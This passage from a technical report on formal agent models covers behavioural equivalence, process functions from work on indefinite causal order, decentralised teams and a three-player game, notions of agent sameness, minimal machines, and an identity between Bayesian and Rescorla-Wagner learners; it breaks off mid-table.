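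Their paper also describes a related problem for algorithms that improve agents step by step. If the policies become deterministic too early, parts of the state space have zero or negligible probability, and changing what the agents do there no longer improves the result. They counter this by updating the policy more cautiously. The same difficulty arises when training an update rule on rewards. While an entry is unused, its value does not affect the reward, so the rewards provide no information about what it should be.

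### Why the joint distribution matters

A weaker definition would compare the distributions of new memories, new hidden states and rewards separately. This makes no difference for deterministic agents, because each of the three has only one possible value, but for random agents the weaker definition can miss differences that affect later rewards.

Take two agents with three memory states, "start", 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. In the start state, both agents choose an action by tossing a fair coin. In states 0 and 1, both play the action with that number and leave the memory unchanged. They differ only in what they store after the coin toss:

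- The repeater stores the action it has just taken, and so plays it again in every later round.
- The switcher stores the other action, and plays that one in every later round.

After one round from the start state, each agent is equally likely to have memory 0 or 1. Their policies are the same, so the new hidden states have the same distribution in every environment, and so do the rewards. From the other two memory states, the agents are identical. The weaker definition would therefore count them as equivalent.

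Suppose both agents are in an environment whose hidden state is the last action, and the reward is 1 when the agent repeats that action and 0 otherwise. In the second round, the repeater always gets 1 and the switcher always gets 0. Their joint distributions differ one round earlier, because after the first round the repeater's memory always equals the hidden state, while the switcher's memory is always the opposite.

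The second round starts from both a memory state and a hidden state, so its outcome depends on how the two are correlated. If two agents have the same joint distribution from every starting pair, the induction from the previous section still works, so their entire runs, including all rewards, have the same distribution.

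## Process functions: one function for each class of agents

The reduced agent, made up of the policy π and the used entries of the update rule, can be written as a single function that takes a memory state and an observation and returns a new memory state and an action. Many functions of this form do not describe any agent. Wilson shows that the ones that do are exactly the process functions, which come from physics research on whether events need a fixed causal order.

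### Exactly one solution

Let w be a function from M × Ω to M × A. We write w_M(m, o) for the new memory it returns and w_A(m, o) for the action.

At first sight, w describes a system that receives an observation and then responds to it. But in Wilson's set-up the observation is the environment's response to the action of the same round. If we fix the hidden state s, the environment turns actions into observations by a function f: A → Ω, with f(a) = O(a, s). So w needs the observation to determine the action, and f needs the action to determine the observation. Joining the two in a loop gives the equation

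o = f(w_A(m, o)).

The function w is a one-input process function if this equation has exactly one solution o for every memory state m and every function f: A → Ω. "One-input" means that w has room for one such function f.

For example, a function fails this condition if actions and observations are bits and w_A(m, o) = o, so that the action equals the observation it causes. This is like a player who always presses the button that lights up, on a machine that chooses which button to light only after the press.

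- Suppose the environment copies the action, so f(a) = a. The equation becomes o = o, which has two solutions, 0 and 1. Nothing determines which button the player presses.
- Suppose the environment negates the action, so f(a) = 1 − a. The equation becomes o = 1 − o, which has no solution. Whichever button the player presses, the other one lights up.

*Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention* (Baumeler and Tselentis, 2020) illustrates the same two failures with time travel. In one story, someone finds a book by their bed that contains a proof of a famous open problem, and later travels back in time to put the book there. The story is consistent, but it would be equally consistent with a different proof. In the other, a robot travels back in time and takes its younger self apart, so it can never make the trip.

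These loops are constraints that have to hold all at once. In an ordinary feedback loop, each output becomes the next input, so a negating loop alternates between 0 and 1. Agents and environments have plenty of this feedback from one round to the next, and it causes no paradoxes.

### The action cannot depend on the observation it causes

Proposition 4.2 in Wilson's paper says that w is a one-input process function exactly when w_A(m, o) does not depend on o.

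One direction is immediate. If the action depends only on m, we can write it as w_A(m), and the equation becomes o = f(w_A(m)). The right-hand side does not contain o, so the equation has exactly one solution.

For the other direction, suppose the action depends on the observation. Then in some memory state m, two observations o₁ and o₂ lead to different actions a₁ and a₂. Choose the environment that responds to a₁ with o₂ and to every other action with o₁.

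1. This environment only ever returns o₁ or o₂, so no other observation can solve the equation.
2. If the observation is o₁, the action is a₁, and the environment returns o₂.
3. If the observation is o₂, the action is a₂, and the environment returns o₁.

The equation has no solution, so w is not a process function.

If this environment instead responds to a₁ with o₁ and to every other action with o₂, the opposite failure occurs, because o₁ and o₂ are both solutions. A function w that allows one kind of failure therefore allows the other. Baumeler and Tselentis prove that this holds for any number of functions inserted into the loop. If every choice of inserted functions gives at most one solution, or every choice gives at least one, then every choice gives exactly one.

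With one bit each for memory, action and observation, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions from M × Ω to M × A. The proposition leaves 64 of them, which is also the number of classes of equivalent agents counted in the previous section.

The proof depends on environments that can react to the current action. If the observation never depends on that action, as when a light comes on before the player presses anything, then f is constant, the equation always has exactly one solution, and every function w is allowed. Wilson builds a general duality on this idea, which becomes important for teams. Each set of permitted environment functions has a dual set, which contains the functions that give exactly one solution with every function in the original set. Permitting more environments leaves fewer functions in the dual set, and vice versa.

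### From agents to process functions and back

Theorem 4.3 states that classes of behaviourally equivalent agents correspond one to one with one-input process functions. Two constructions give the correspondence.

- From an agent (π, U) to a process function: w(m, o) = (U(m, π(m), o), π(m)).
- From a process function w to an agent: π(m) = w_A(m) and U(m, a, o) = w_M(m, o).

The proof has three steps.

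1. The function built from an agent is always a process function. Its action is π(m), which does not depend on o, so Proposition 4.2 applies.
2. Two agents give the same process function exactly when they are equivalent. This is the entry-by-entry test again, since w consists of the policy and the used entries.
3. Every process function comes from some agent. If we turn w into an agent and that agent back into a function, we get (w_M(m, o), w_A(m)), which is w again.

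The correspondence also preserves what happens in a round. If we join w to an environment in hidden state s, the only solution for the observation is o = O(π(m), s). Feeding o back into w gives the new memory U(m, π(m), o), and the environment supplies T(π(m), s) and R(π(m), s), so the result is the agent's one-round map.

The round trip in the other direction can change the agent. The cancelling agent has π(m) = m and U(m, a, o) = o XOR a XOR m. Its process function is

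w(m, o) = (o XOR m XOR m, m) = (o, m).

Turning this function back into an agent gives the copying agent, which differs from the original agent but is equivalent to it. In general, converting an agent to its process function and back gives the standard representative of its class, because w does not contain the unused entries.

The function w(m, o) = (o, m) just swaps its inputs. What it does becomes clearer if we treat w as a higher-order function, which takes a function as its input and returns another function. Insert f: A → Ω into a process function, and the result is a function on memory states,

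m ↦ w_M(m, f(w_A(m))).

For the copying and cancelling agents, this is m ↦ f(m), so the memory changes in the same way the environment responds to an action. In Wilson's theory, process functions can be plugged into one another, and the swap is the identity because it returns any function inserted into it unchanged.

### Moore machines

Computer scientists have long called the pair (π, δ), where δ(m, o) is the new memory w_M(m, o), a Moore machine. This is an automaton whose output depends only on its state and whose next state depends on its current state and its input. Here the memory state is the machine's state, the action is its output and the observation is its input. Rubinstein's machines for the repeated prisoner's dilemma have the same form. The pair (π, δ) differs from the textbook definition only in that a Moore machine usually has a fixed starting state.

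In a Mealy machine, by contrast, the output can also depend on the current input. By Proposition 4.2, a machine whose output does depend on it fails in some environment that reacts to the current action. An agent that observes before it acts works like a Mealy machine, but it avoids this problem because its observation is already fixed when it acts.

### Where process functions come from

An ordinary quantum circuit specifies an order for its operations. In 2012 Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner proposed a framework without this requirement. It assumes that ordinary quantum mechanics holds inside each laboratory, but not that the laboratories are connected in any definite causal order (Shmueli, *What Can Be Computed with Indefinite Causal Structure?*, 2026). A process matrix connects the laboratories. It takes their operations as inputs and returns one overall operation, so it is a higher-order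 quantum operation. *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026) reviews the framework and notes that a growing number of experiments report processes with indefinite causal order.

Process functions are the classical, deterministic case of this framework. Baumeler and Wolf's *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points* (2015) characterises them by the condition that exactly one solution exists.

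Process functions leave out chance, and a consistent random process is not always a random choice between them. *Nonclassicality in correlations without causal order* (2023) describes a random classical process that mixes two loops in equal parts. Each loop leads to a contradiction on its own, but the mixture does not. Results about process functions therefore do not automatically carry over to random strategies for teams.

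In physics, w stands for the surroundings, such as the spacetime containing a laboratory, and the inserted function f is an operation that someone in the laboratory chooses to perform. Wilson reverses these roles.

| Part of the mathematics | In physics | In Wilson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The process function w | the surroundings | the agent |
| The inserted function f | an operation in a laboratory | the environment's response |
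| What w passes to f | what the laboratory receives | the action |
| What f passes to w | what the laboratory sends out | the observation |
| The other input and output of w | the past and the future | the old and the new memory |

Results can be translated from one reading to the other. Baumeler and Tselentis prove that a process function for a single laboratory must be constant, and they interpret this to mean that nobody can send a signal to their own past. Their result is the physical counterpart of Proposition 4.2. *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) points out that the laboratory can still apply any operation. In Wilson's reading, the environment has that freedom and can respond to the agent's action in any way.

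In a related change of perspective within physics, Leitherer, Simonov and colleagues (2026) note in *Bell scenarios encode classical non-causality* that the same list of events can be read from the side of the process or the laboratories, with inputs and outputs exchanged. In *Higher-order circuits*, Wilson (2026) develops a general theory of circuits with holes, and lists environments, interactive games and agent policies among the things a hole can represent.

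### Decentralised teams

So far the agent has been a single system. A team of n members can also count as one agent, whose memory, action and observation are lists with one entry per member: m = (m₁, …, mₙ), a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and o = (o₁, …, oₙ). The environment is then a decentralised POMDP (dec-POMDP), in which all members share one reward.

The team is decentralised if every member acts on its own information alone. Formally, member i has its own policy πᵢ and update rule Uᵢ, and

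- π(m) = (π₁(m₁), …, πₙ(mₙ)),
- U(m, a, o) = (U₁(m₁, a₁, o₁), …, Uₙ(mₙ, aₙ, oₙ)).

Suppose the corresponding members of two decentralised teams have the same sets of memory states, actions and observations. By the entry-by-entry test, the teams are equivalent exactly when their joint policies agree and the used entries of their joint updates agree.

1. The joint policies agree exactly when πᵢ(mᵢ) is the same in both teams for every member i and every mᵢ.
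2. A used entry of the joint update is a list whose i-th item is Uᵢ(mᵢ, πᵢ(mᵢ), oᵢ). This item depends only on member i's own memory and observation, so the lists agree for all m and o exactly when each member's used entries agree.

These are the conditions for each member to be equivalent to its counterpart, so two decentralised teams are equivalent exactly when their corresponding members are. For instance, a team of two copying agents is equivalent to a team of two cancelling agents, and to a team with one of each. A designer can replace one member with an equivalent one without checking the rest of the team.

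Decentralised teams make up a tiny share of all joint agents. A team of two members, each with one bit of memory, one of action and one of observation, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible classes. If the members share everything, they form a single agent with four memory states, four actions and four observations, which has 4²⁰ possible classes, or about 1.1 trillion.

### Update formulas that refer to a teammate

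An update formula can refer to a teammate's action even though the team does not need that information. Suppose two warehouse robots work together, and robot 1 clears its memory whenever robot 2 sounds its horn. As written, this team is not decentralised, because robot 1's update depends on what robot 2 does. But if robot 2's policy never sounds the horn, the entries that clear the memory are never used, so the team is equivalent to one in which robot 1's update does not depend on robot 2's actions.

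The information can also cancel out. When two members each play their own memory bit, member 1 might store o₁ XOR a₂ XOR m₂. This formula depends on the teammate's action a₂ and memory m₂, but a₂ = m₂ whenever the entry is used, so member 1 always stores o₁, just as a copying agent would.

The process function shows whether a team needs this information. Wilson defines decentralised process functions and proves that they correspond to decentralised agents. The test is to compute w for the team as written and check whether each member's action depends only on its own memory, and its new memory only on its own old memory and observation. If so, the standard representative is an equivalent decentralised team, and its members can run on separate machines with no connection between them. If not, no equivalent team is decentralised. Checking the formulas alone would have given the wrong answer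 for both examples.

### Actions that depend on a teammate's observation

In many dec-POMDPs, a member's action does not affect what its teammates observe in the same round. Wilson calls such environments observation-independent. For any given hidden state, each member i then has its own function fᵢ: Aᵢ → Ωᵢ. A multi-input process function must give exactly one solution for every list f₁, …, fₙ of such functions, but need not do so for environments in which observations depend on several members' actions. This requirement covers fewer environments, so by the duality more functions meet it.

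The additional functions let a member's action depend on a teammate's observation from the same round. For example, member 1 acts, and member 2 then acts on what member 1 observed. This is consistent in an observation-independent environment because member 2's action cannot change that observation.

*What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues, 2026) gives a test, using no environments, for which combinations are allowed. For a fixed memory state, w is a process function if and only if, for every two different lists of observations, at least one member has different observations in the two lists but takes the same action in both.

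The test can be justified in a few steps.

1. Suppose a pair of lists fails the test. Then every member whose observation differs between the lists also takes different actions. We can therefore give each of these members an environment function that returns the observation from the first list after one action and the observation from the second list after the other. For the remaining members, choose a function that always returns their shared observation. Both lists are now solutions, so w is not a process function.
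2. Suppose every pair passes. If some choice of f₁, …, fₙ had two solutions, one member would take the same action in both and get different observations. This is impossible, because fᵢ gives only one observation for each action. There is therefore never more than one solution.
3. By the result of Baumeler and Tselentis, there is then always exactly one.

A team of one member passes the test only if it takes the same action after any two observations, which is Proposition 4.2. In a team of two, if member 1's action depended on o₂ and member 2's action depended on o₁, we could change both observations so that both actions changed, and that pair of lists would fail the test. Leitherer and colleagues state the general rule that in a two-party process function, at most one party's input can depend on the other's output. One of the two members can therefore always act first.

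With three members this is no longer true. In the Lugano process, each member's action depends on the observations of both teammates:

- member 1 plays 1 if o₃ = 1 and o₂ = 0, and otherwise 0;
- member 2 plays 1 if o₁ = 1 and o₃ = 0, and otherwise 0;
- member 3 plays 1 if o₂ = 1 and o₁ = 0, and otherwise 0.

None of the three can go first, since each needs to know what the other two observe. Yet all 28 pairs of observation lists pass the test, so no observation-independent environment leads to a paradox. According to Dourdent and colleagues, this is because the third member controls each connection between the other two, and the connections switched on at any one time never form a loop. If each member instead played the observation of the member before it, the lists 000 and 111 would fail the test, because all three observations and all three actions differ.

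### A game for three players

Wilson uses a game from Baumeler and Wolf's *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order* (2015) to construct a dec-POMDP in which a strategy without a causal order earns more than strategies with one.

Each of three players has a bit. The bits are random, with all eight combinations equally likely, and stay the same for the whole run. In every round each player plays 0 or 1 and observes its own bit, whatever it plays. After some warm-up rounds without reward, the team earns 1 in each round in which its actions follow this rule, and 0 otherwise:

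- if at most one of the three bits is 1, each player has to play the bit of the player before it, with player 3 counting as the one before player 1;
- if two or three bits are 1, each player has to play the opposite of the next player's bit, with player 1 counting as the one after player 3.

Only one combination of actions wins for each combination of bits.

| Bits of players 1, 2 and 3 | Winning actions |
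|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

The table is exactly the Lugano process, so a team that uses it wins every reward round.

A strategy has a definite causal order if some player can act without knowing what the others observe in that round and, once that player's observation is fixed, the same is true among the remaining players. Wilson also requires memory to be decentralised between rounds, so each player's new memory can depend only on its own old memory and observation. Under these conditions, the team's average reward is at most 3/4 per reward round.

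1. The starting memories are fixed, and each player only ever observes its own bit. A player's memory can therefore never contain anything about the other two bits.
2. The player who acts first in a round has to choose its action from its own bit alone.
3. Suppose this is player 1. In the four rows of the table where its bit is 0, its winning action is 0 three times and 1 once. The same is true of the four rows where its bit is 1. Whatever it does, it is wrong in at least one row out of four.
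4. The table has the same pattern for players 2 and 3, so it makes no difference who goes first.

A team can reach this limit with a process that Leitherer and colleagues use as a step towards the Lugano process. Player 1 always plays 0, and the other two follow the Lugano rules. Player 1's bit determines which of the other two acts next. The team loses only when the bits are 001 or 101, so it wins in six of the eight cases.

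Over eight reward rounds without discounting, the best strategy with a definite causal order yields a total reward of 6 on average, and the Lugano process yields 8. With discounting, the ratio is still 3 to 4.

### What the advantage depends on

Agents defined by a policy and an update rule cannot carry out either of these strategies, because some players' actions depend on what other players observe in the same round. An ordinary decentralised team does much worse because each player can use only its own bit. Checking all 64 combinations of such rules shows that none wins for more than two of the eight combinations of bits, and the team can reach two by always playing 0.

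An ordinary agent with shared memory, however, can win every time. Wilson points out that if memory did not have to be decentralised, a strategy with a definite causal order could record the three bits during a warm-up round and then use them.

| Strategy | Signals between players within a round | Memory | Highest average reward over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decentralised team | none | separate | 2 |
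| Definite causal order | yes, in some order | separate | 6 |
| Lugano process | yes, with no player first | separate | 8 |
| Ordinary agent after a warm-up round | none | shared | 8 |

The advantage of the Lugano process thus depends on an unusual combination of rules, in which players can use each other's observations within a round but cannot remember them afterwards. Separate memories make sense in some settings, but a team that can exchange observations within a round could often store them too.

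It is also unclear how a team would carry out such a strategy in general. In this game it is easy because the observations do not depend on the actions, so a referee could read the three bits and tell each player what to play. If each player's observation depended on its own action, the referee would have to know in advance how the environment would respond and then find the one consistent solution.

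Wilson leaves open whether strategies without a causal order help in any practical dec-POMDP that researchers already study, and how efficiently a team could construct or learn them. The 2026 conference version again lists practical problems as future work.

Dourdent and colleagues (2026) also show that an earlier shortcut for recognising process functions was incomplete, because it missed loops that pass through all the parties. Leitherer and colleagues (2026) prove that process functions are the same mathematical objects as certain joint measurements in Bell experiments, which physicists use to study correlations between distant laboratories.

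Baumeler and Wolf found that deterministic classical processes of manageable size can solve only yes-or-no problems in which every answer, yes or no, has exactly one short proof that a computer can check quickly. Shmueli later proved that general process matrices can efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. No one knows whether it is possible to build a device that runs general process matrices.

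## Comparing agents whose memories differ

Behavioural equivalence is defined only for agents that share a memory space, and agents from different designers rarely do. If one agent keeps a list of everything it has observed and another keeps a running average, the definition does not cover them, even if they always act alike. Comparing them requires a looser definition of equivalence.

### Five notions, from strict to loose

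The loosest notions of sameness depend on an agent's starting memory, so in this section each agent has a specified starting memory m₀. A memory state is reachable if some sequence of observations leads to it from m₀. Two deterministic agents can be the same in five ways, listed here in order of strictness.

- Identical rules: they have the same starting memory, the same policy and the same update table.
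- Behavioural equivalence: they have the same starting memory, the same policy and the same used entries.
- Equality up to renaming: a one-to-one matching f pairs the memory states of one agent with those of the other, and pairs their starting memories. Matched states choose the same action, so π₂(f(m)) = π₁(m), and the same observation leads from matched states to matched states, so δ₂(f(m), o) = f(δ₁(m, o)).
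- Equality on reachable memory: such a matching exists between the reachable memory states of the two agents, whatever the other states do.
- Input-output equivalence: in every environment, each history of actions and observations has the same probability under both agents.

Each notion implies the next, but none implies the one before it. For example, the copying and cancelling agents are behaviourally equivalent but have different rules.

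The agent that stores the opposite of each observation and plays the opposite of its bit, so that π(m) = 1 − m and U(m, a, o) = 1 − o, is a renamed version of the copying agent. When the renamed agent starts at 1, it acts the same way as the copying agent started at 0. On the button machine, the copying agent's bit goes through 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the renamed agent's bit goes through 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each agent presses 0, 1 and 1 and earns 5.23. They are not behaviourally equivalent, because in memory state 0 the copying agent plays 0 and the renamed agent plays 1.

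Two versions of the copying agent show why reachability matters. Each has a spare memory state, 2, that no observation leads to. One version would play 0 in that state, and the other would play 1. If both start in state 0, they always behave the same way. But no renaming of all three states makes the versions match, because the first has two states that play 0 and the second has only one.

The recorder and the eraser always play 0, so they are input-output equivalent from any starting state. When both start in memory state 0, the recorder can reach both of its memory states but the eraser can reach only one, so their reachable memories do not match.

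For agents with one bit each of memory, action and observation, we can count how many are distinct under each notion of equivalence. There are 1,024 such agents, each with two possible starts, giving 2,048 combinations of agent and start.

| Notion | Pair that meets it but not the stricter notion above | Classes on one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | | 2,048 |
| Behavioural equivalence | copying and cancelling agents | 128 |
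| Equality up to renaming | copying and renamed agents | 64 |
| Equality on reachable memory | two copying agents with different spare states | 50 |
| Input-output equivalence | recorder and eraser | 26 |

Renaming the states reduces the 128 classes to 64, because each agent has a mirror image that starts at the opposite bit. Of these, 16 never leave their starting state, so only their action in that state matters. They merge into two classes of constant agents, one for each action, which leaves 50. Another 24 reach both states but take the same action in each, so they join the two constant classes, which leaves 26.

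The term "behavioural equivalence" can mislead. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* uses it to mean only that systems produce the same outputs over time, and contrasts it with isomorphism, where one system is a structural copy of another. This meaning is close to input-output equivalence, at the less strict end of the table.

### When the memory is the full history

Alexander and colleagues define equivalence for deterministic agents that remember everything. Such an agent is a function π from histories to actions. In their set-up, the agent observes before it acts, so a history begins with an observation. A history is possible for π if every action in it is the one π would pick at that point. Two agents π₁ and π₂ are "traditionally equivalent" if π₁(h) = π₂(h) for every history h that is possible for π₁.

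The order of the agents does not matter, even though the definition mentions only what is possible for π₁. Suppose the definition holds, but the agents disagree on some history that is possible for π₂, and take the shortest such history. The agents agree on all its shorter beginnings, so π₁ would have picked the same actions along the way. The history is therefore possible for π₁ too, so by the definition the agents agree on it, which is a contradiction.

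If an agent's memory is its history, its reachable memory states are exactly its possible histories, so traditional equivalence is equality on reachable memory. For these agents, traditional equivalence is also the same as input-output equivalence. Two agents that agree on every possible history produce the same run in any environment. If they disagree on a possible history, they produce different runs in an environment that supplies the observations in that history.

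Behavioural equivalence is stricter because its definition lets a round start from any memory state, so the policies must agree on every history, including impossible ones. All agents of this kind have the same update rule, so their used entries agree whenever their policies do. Two different policies on histories are therefore never behaviourally equivalent.

Alexander and colleagues describe two agents that are traditionally equivalent but not behaviourally equivalent. One always takes action a. The other does the same, except after one history in which it has just taken action b and received a certain observation with no reward, when it takes b again. Neither agent ever takes b a first time, so this history is impossible for both, which makes them traditionally equivalent. But if someone loaded the history into their memories, they would act differently.

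In the two-agent tiger problem, all 3⁴³ three-round plans for one agent are distinct under behavioural equivalence. Traditional equivalence groups them into 2,187 classes, one for each plan based on observations alone. Each class has 3³⁶ members, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

### What rewards can reveal

Although input-output equivalence is defined without rewards, two agents are equivalent in this sense exactly when they earn equal rewards in every environment, provided that environments can reward any action.

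For an agent that may act at random, let P(h) be the probability that it takes the actions in h if it receives the observations in h. The probability of h in a particular environment is P(h) times a factor that depends only on the environment. Two agents are therefore input-output equivalent exactly when they have the same P(h) for every history h. (The environment's factor could be zero and hide a difference, but with finitely many observations an environment that picks each one at random gives every history a positive factor.)

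Now take any history h with t actions and build an environment for it. Whatever the agent does, this environment shows the observations in h, in order. It pays 1 in round t if all the agent's actions so far match those in h, and it pays nothing at any other time. Its hidden state has to record only the number of the round and whether the actions have matched. With discount factor γ > 0 and a horizon of at least t rounds, the agent's expected cumulative reward is

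γᵗ⁻¹ × P(h).

If two agents have equal expected rewards in every environment, they have equal expected rewards in this one, so P(h) is the same for both. Since h was arbitrary, they are input-output equivalent. For deterministic agents, P(h) is always 0 or 1, so equivalence means that the two take the same action after every sequence of observations.

A proposition in Alexander's *Private memory confers no advantage* states the converse, that input-output equivalent agents have the same expected total reward in every environment. Alexander does not discount rewards, so the total may be undefined, for example if rewards of 1 and −1 alternate forever. If it is undefined for one agent, it is also undefined for the other.

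Comparing agents' rewards can therefore reveal any difference in how they act, but not differences in memory that never affect their actions. The argument depends on being free to choose any environment. If no available environment ever rewarded a certain action, agents could differ in when they take it and still earn the same rewards.

### Does private memory help?

Alexander uses input-output equivalence to settle whether an agent that already sees its full history of observations and actions can do anything more if it also writes private notes. The environment cannot read these notes. The agent's next action and next note may both be random, and both may depend on the history and on all its earlier notes.

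Private notes do not let an agent behave in ways that agents without notes cannot. If the notes are deterministic, the agent can recompute them from the history. Random notes are harder to deal with because the history does not determine them, but Alexander proves that for every agent with private notes, there is an agent without notes that produces each history with the same probability as the first agent in every environment.

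The agent without notes takes action a after history h with probability

π′(a | h) = P(h followed by a) / P(h),

where P refers to the original agent. The ratio is the probability that the original agent would take a next, given that it has acted as in h so far. If P(h) is zero, π′ takes some fixed default action instead.

The proof builds up histories one item at a time and shows that the two agents always give them equal probabilities.

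1. The empty history has probability 1 under both agents.
2. Suppose h has the same probability under both, and the next item is an observation. The environment picks it on the basis of h alone, so both probabilities are multiplied by the same number.
3. Suppose the next item is an action a. The probability under the original agent changes by the factor P(h followed by a) / P(h). The new agent was built to take a with exactly this probability, so the factor is the same.
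4. If P(h) is zero, neither agent ever produces h, and the default action makes no difference.

The second step works only if the notes are private. If the environment could read them, the next observation might depend on more than h. Alexander also excludes environments that can simulate the agent, which a later section covers.

Here is an example. An agent has two coins. One gives 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. At the start the agent picks a coin at random and notes which one it is. In every round it tosses that coin and plays the result. The agent without notes has no coin to remember. It plays 1 with probability 0.5 in the first round. If it did play 1, the probability for the second round is

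(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82,

and after two 1s it is 0.365 / 0.41, or about 0.89. The formula treats the agent's own past actions as evidence about which coin the original agent would be holding. Alexander's theorem generalises an earlier result about agents like this one, which pick one of several agents at random and then follow it.

An agent can also use randomness only in writing its notes. For example, it might toss a fair coin in the first round, note the result, and play that result in every later round. An agent without notes that has the same input-output behaviour has to choose at random in the second round, and can then use its history to repeat that choice.

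Doing without notes takes more computation. With finitely many possible notes, computing P(h) generally means running the original agent on a number of note sequences that grows exponentially with the length of h. For one-bit notes and 20 rounds, that is about a million sequences. With infinitely many possible notes, computing P(h) means summing infinite series.

The exponential cost arises because the original agent can consult all its old notes. For an agent in the form (π, U), only the current memory state matters, and a well-known shortcut applies. A program can store one number w(m) for each memory state m, the probability that the agent has taken the actions so far and is now in state m. After action a and observation o, the new numbers are

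w′(m′) = Σₘ w(m) × π(a | m) × U(m′ | m, a, o),

and their sum is P(h). This takes about |M|² multiplications per round, so the total cost grows only in proportion to the length of the history.

Alexander's paper shows that private memory confers no advantage on an agent that already has its complete history, though the title can be read more broadly. An agent whose only memory is a few bits can gain a great deal from one more bit, as the tracking task of Kutay and colleagues demonstrates.

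### The smallest equivalent machine

Although memory can vary this much without affecting what an agent does, the amount a given behaviour needs can be determined exactly for deterministic agents. This result goes back to the Myhill–Nerode theorem in automata theory, and a 2026 post, *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, works it out for agents.

Two histories of observations belong together if no future observations would ever make the agent act differently after one than after the other. This sorts all histories into classes, and the classes can serve as memory states:

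- the starting state is the class of the empty history;
- if the agent is in the class of history h and observes o, it moves to the class of h followed by o;
- its action is the one that the original agent takes after any history in the class.

The update is well defined because two histories in the same class stay in the same class after the same new observation. The resulting machine acts like the original agent, and no equivalent machine has fewer states. If two histories lead an equivalent machine to the same state, it responds identically to any later observations, so the histories are in the same class. Every equivalent machine therefore needs at least one state per class.

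The post's agent outputs 1 until it has observed two 1s in a row, and 0 from then on. Its histories fall into three classes: those that already contain "11", those that do not but end in 1, and the rest. If the agent observes one more 1, it outputs 0 in the second class but still outputs 1 in the third, so three states are necessary and sufficient.

Some simple rules need infinitely many states. Another agent in the post outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s it has observed is a perfect square. After observing k² 1s, it must observe another 2k + 1 to reach the next square. This number is different for each k, so histories with different values of k are in different classes and no finite memory is enough.

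The agents in the post observe before they act, which can change the number of states they need. Such an agent needs only one state to repeat the latest observation, because it has just received that observation when it acts. Agents that act first, like the ones in the rest of this report, have to remember the observation until the next round, so the copying agent's two states are the minimum for them.

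Discarding an agent's unreachable memory states and merging those that act alike gives its smallest machine. For example, an agent that keeps its full history and plays the latest observation, or 0 if there is none yet, has infinitely many memory states. But its histories fall into two classes, and its smallest machine is the copying agent started at 0. Two deterministic agents satisfy input-output equivalence, the loosest of the five notions, exactly when their smallest machines are equal up to renaming states.

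More states may be merged when behaviour only has to match in a single environment, because some observations never occur there. On a machine whose light always shows 0, the copying agent plays 0 in every round after the first, and one state is enough to reproduce that. Abel and colleagues base a definition of convergence on this idea. They take the smallest number of states that reproduces an agent's behaviour in one environment from time t onwards, which never rises as t grows. The agent's behaviour has converged once this number can no longer fall. A learner that settles permanently on one arm of a slot machine needs only one state from then on.

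### The version for random agents

The canonical agent model of Baltieri and colleagues extends this construction to agents that act at random. Two histories h and h′ share a state if

Pr(future actions | future observations, h) = Pr(future actions | future observations, h′)

for all possible future observations. One can think of this as a battery of tests. Each test fixes a finite sequence of observations and asks how likely the agent is to respond with a given sequence of actions. The histories now include the agent's own actions, since these are random.

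For each state and observation, the model gives the probability of each pair of next action and next state. The current state, observation and action together determine the next state, so anyone who watches the agent's actions and observations can track the model's state exactly.

Because of this last property, the canonical model can have more states than the agent, which never happens with deterministic agents. The agent with the two coins needs only two private notes. Suppose we apply the rule to its histories from the first round onwards. If the agent has played 1 d more times than it has played 0, the odds that it holds the coin that favours 1 are 9ᵈ to 1. Each value of d gives different odds, and so a different probability for the next action. The model therefore has a separate state for every integer d.

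Baltieri and colleagues describe the same effect on the environment's side. Their example has one hidden bit, an action that resets it at random and an action that leaves it alone. The agent sees only noisy readings of the bit. The longer it leaves the bit alone, the more distinct beliefs its readings can support, so a model that covers all action sequences has infinitely many states. They then pair the environment with a controller that has three memory states and never leaves the bit alone for more than two rounds in a row. When the model is restricted to what this pairing can produce, it is finite. The agent's model can also be restricted, to the observations that the paired environment can produce.

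### Two learners that always agree

Psychologists have long used two different models of learning. In one, people hold a probability distribution over what might be true and update it by Bayes' rule. In the other, named after Rescorla and Wagner, they hold a single estimate and correct it by a fraction of the latest error. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) show in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that a Bayesian learner and a Rescorla–Wagner learner make exactly the same choices on one simple task.

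The task has two buttons, 0 and 1. Button 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise gives 0. Button 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise gives 0. p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and stays fixed for a block of 30 presses. A reward of 1 from button 1 is evidence for a high p, and so is a reward of 0 from button 0. We can therefore code each result as r = 1 if the button's number equals the reward, and r = 0 otherwise. Then r is 1 with probability p, whichever button the learner presses.

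- The Bayesian learner keeps two counts, both of which start at 1. It adds 1 to the first count if r = 1 and to the second if r = 0. Together they describe a Beta distribution over p, whose mean is the first count divided by the sum of both.
- The Rescorla-Wagner learner keeps an estimate s, which starts at 1/2. After n earlier results, a new result r moves it by (r − s)/(n + 3). The learning rate therefore shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 and so on.

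Both press button 1 if their estimate of p is above 1/2, and otherwise button 0.

A short calculation shows that the two estimates are always equal. After n results, the Bayesian learner's counts add up to n + 2. If the mean is s, the first count is (n + 2)s. A new result r raises the first count by r and the sum by 1, so the new mean is

((n + 2)s + r) / (n + 3) = s + (r − s)/(n + 3),

which is the Rescorla-Wagner step. The learners start with the same estimate, so by induction they always have the same one. In the following run, none of the first three presses earns a reward.

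| Round | Estimate | Button | Reward | r | New counts | Rescorla-Wagner step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1/2 + (1 − 1/2)/3 = 2/3 |
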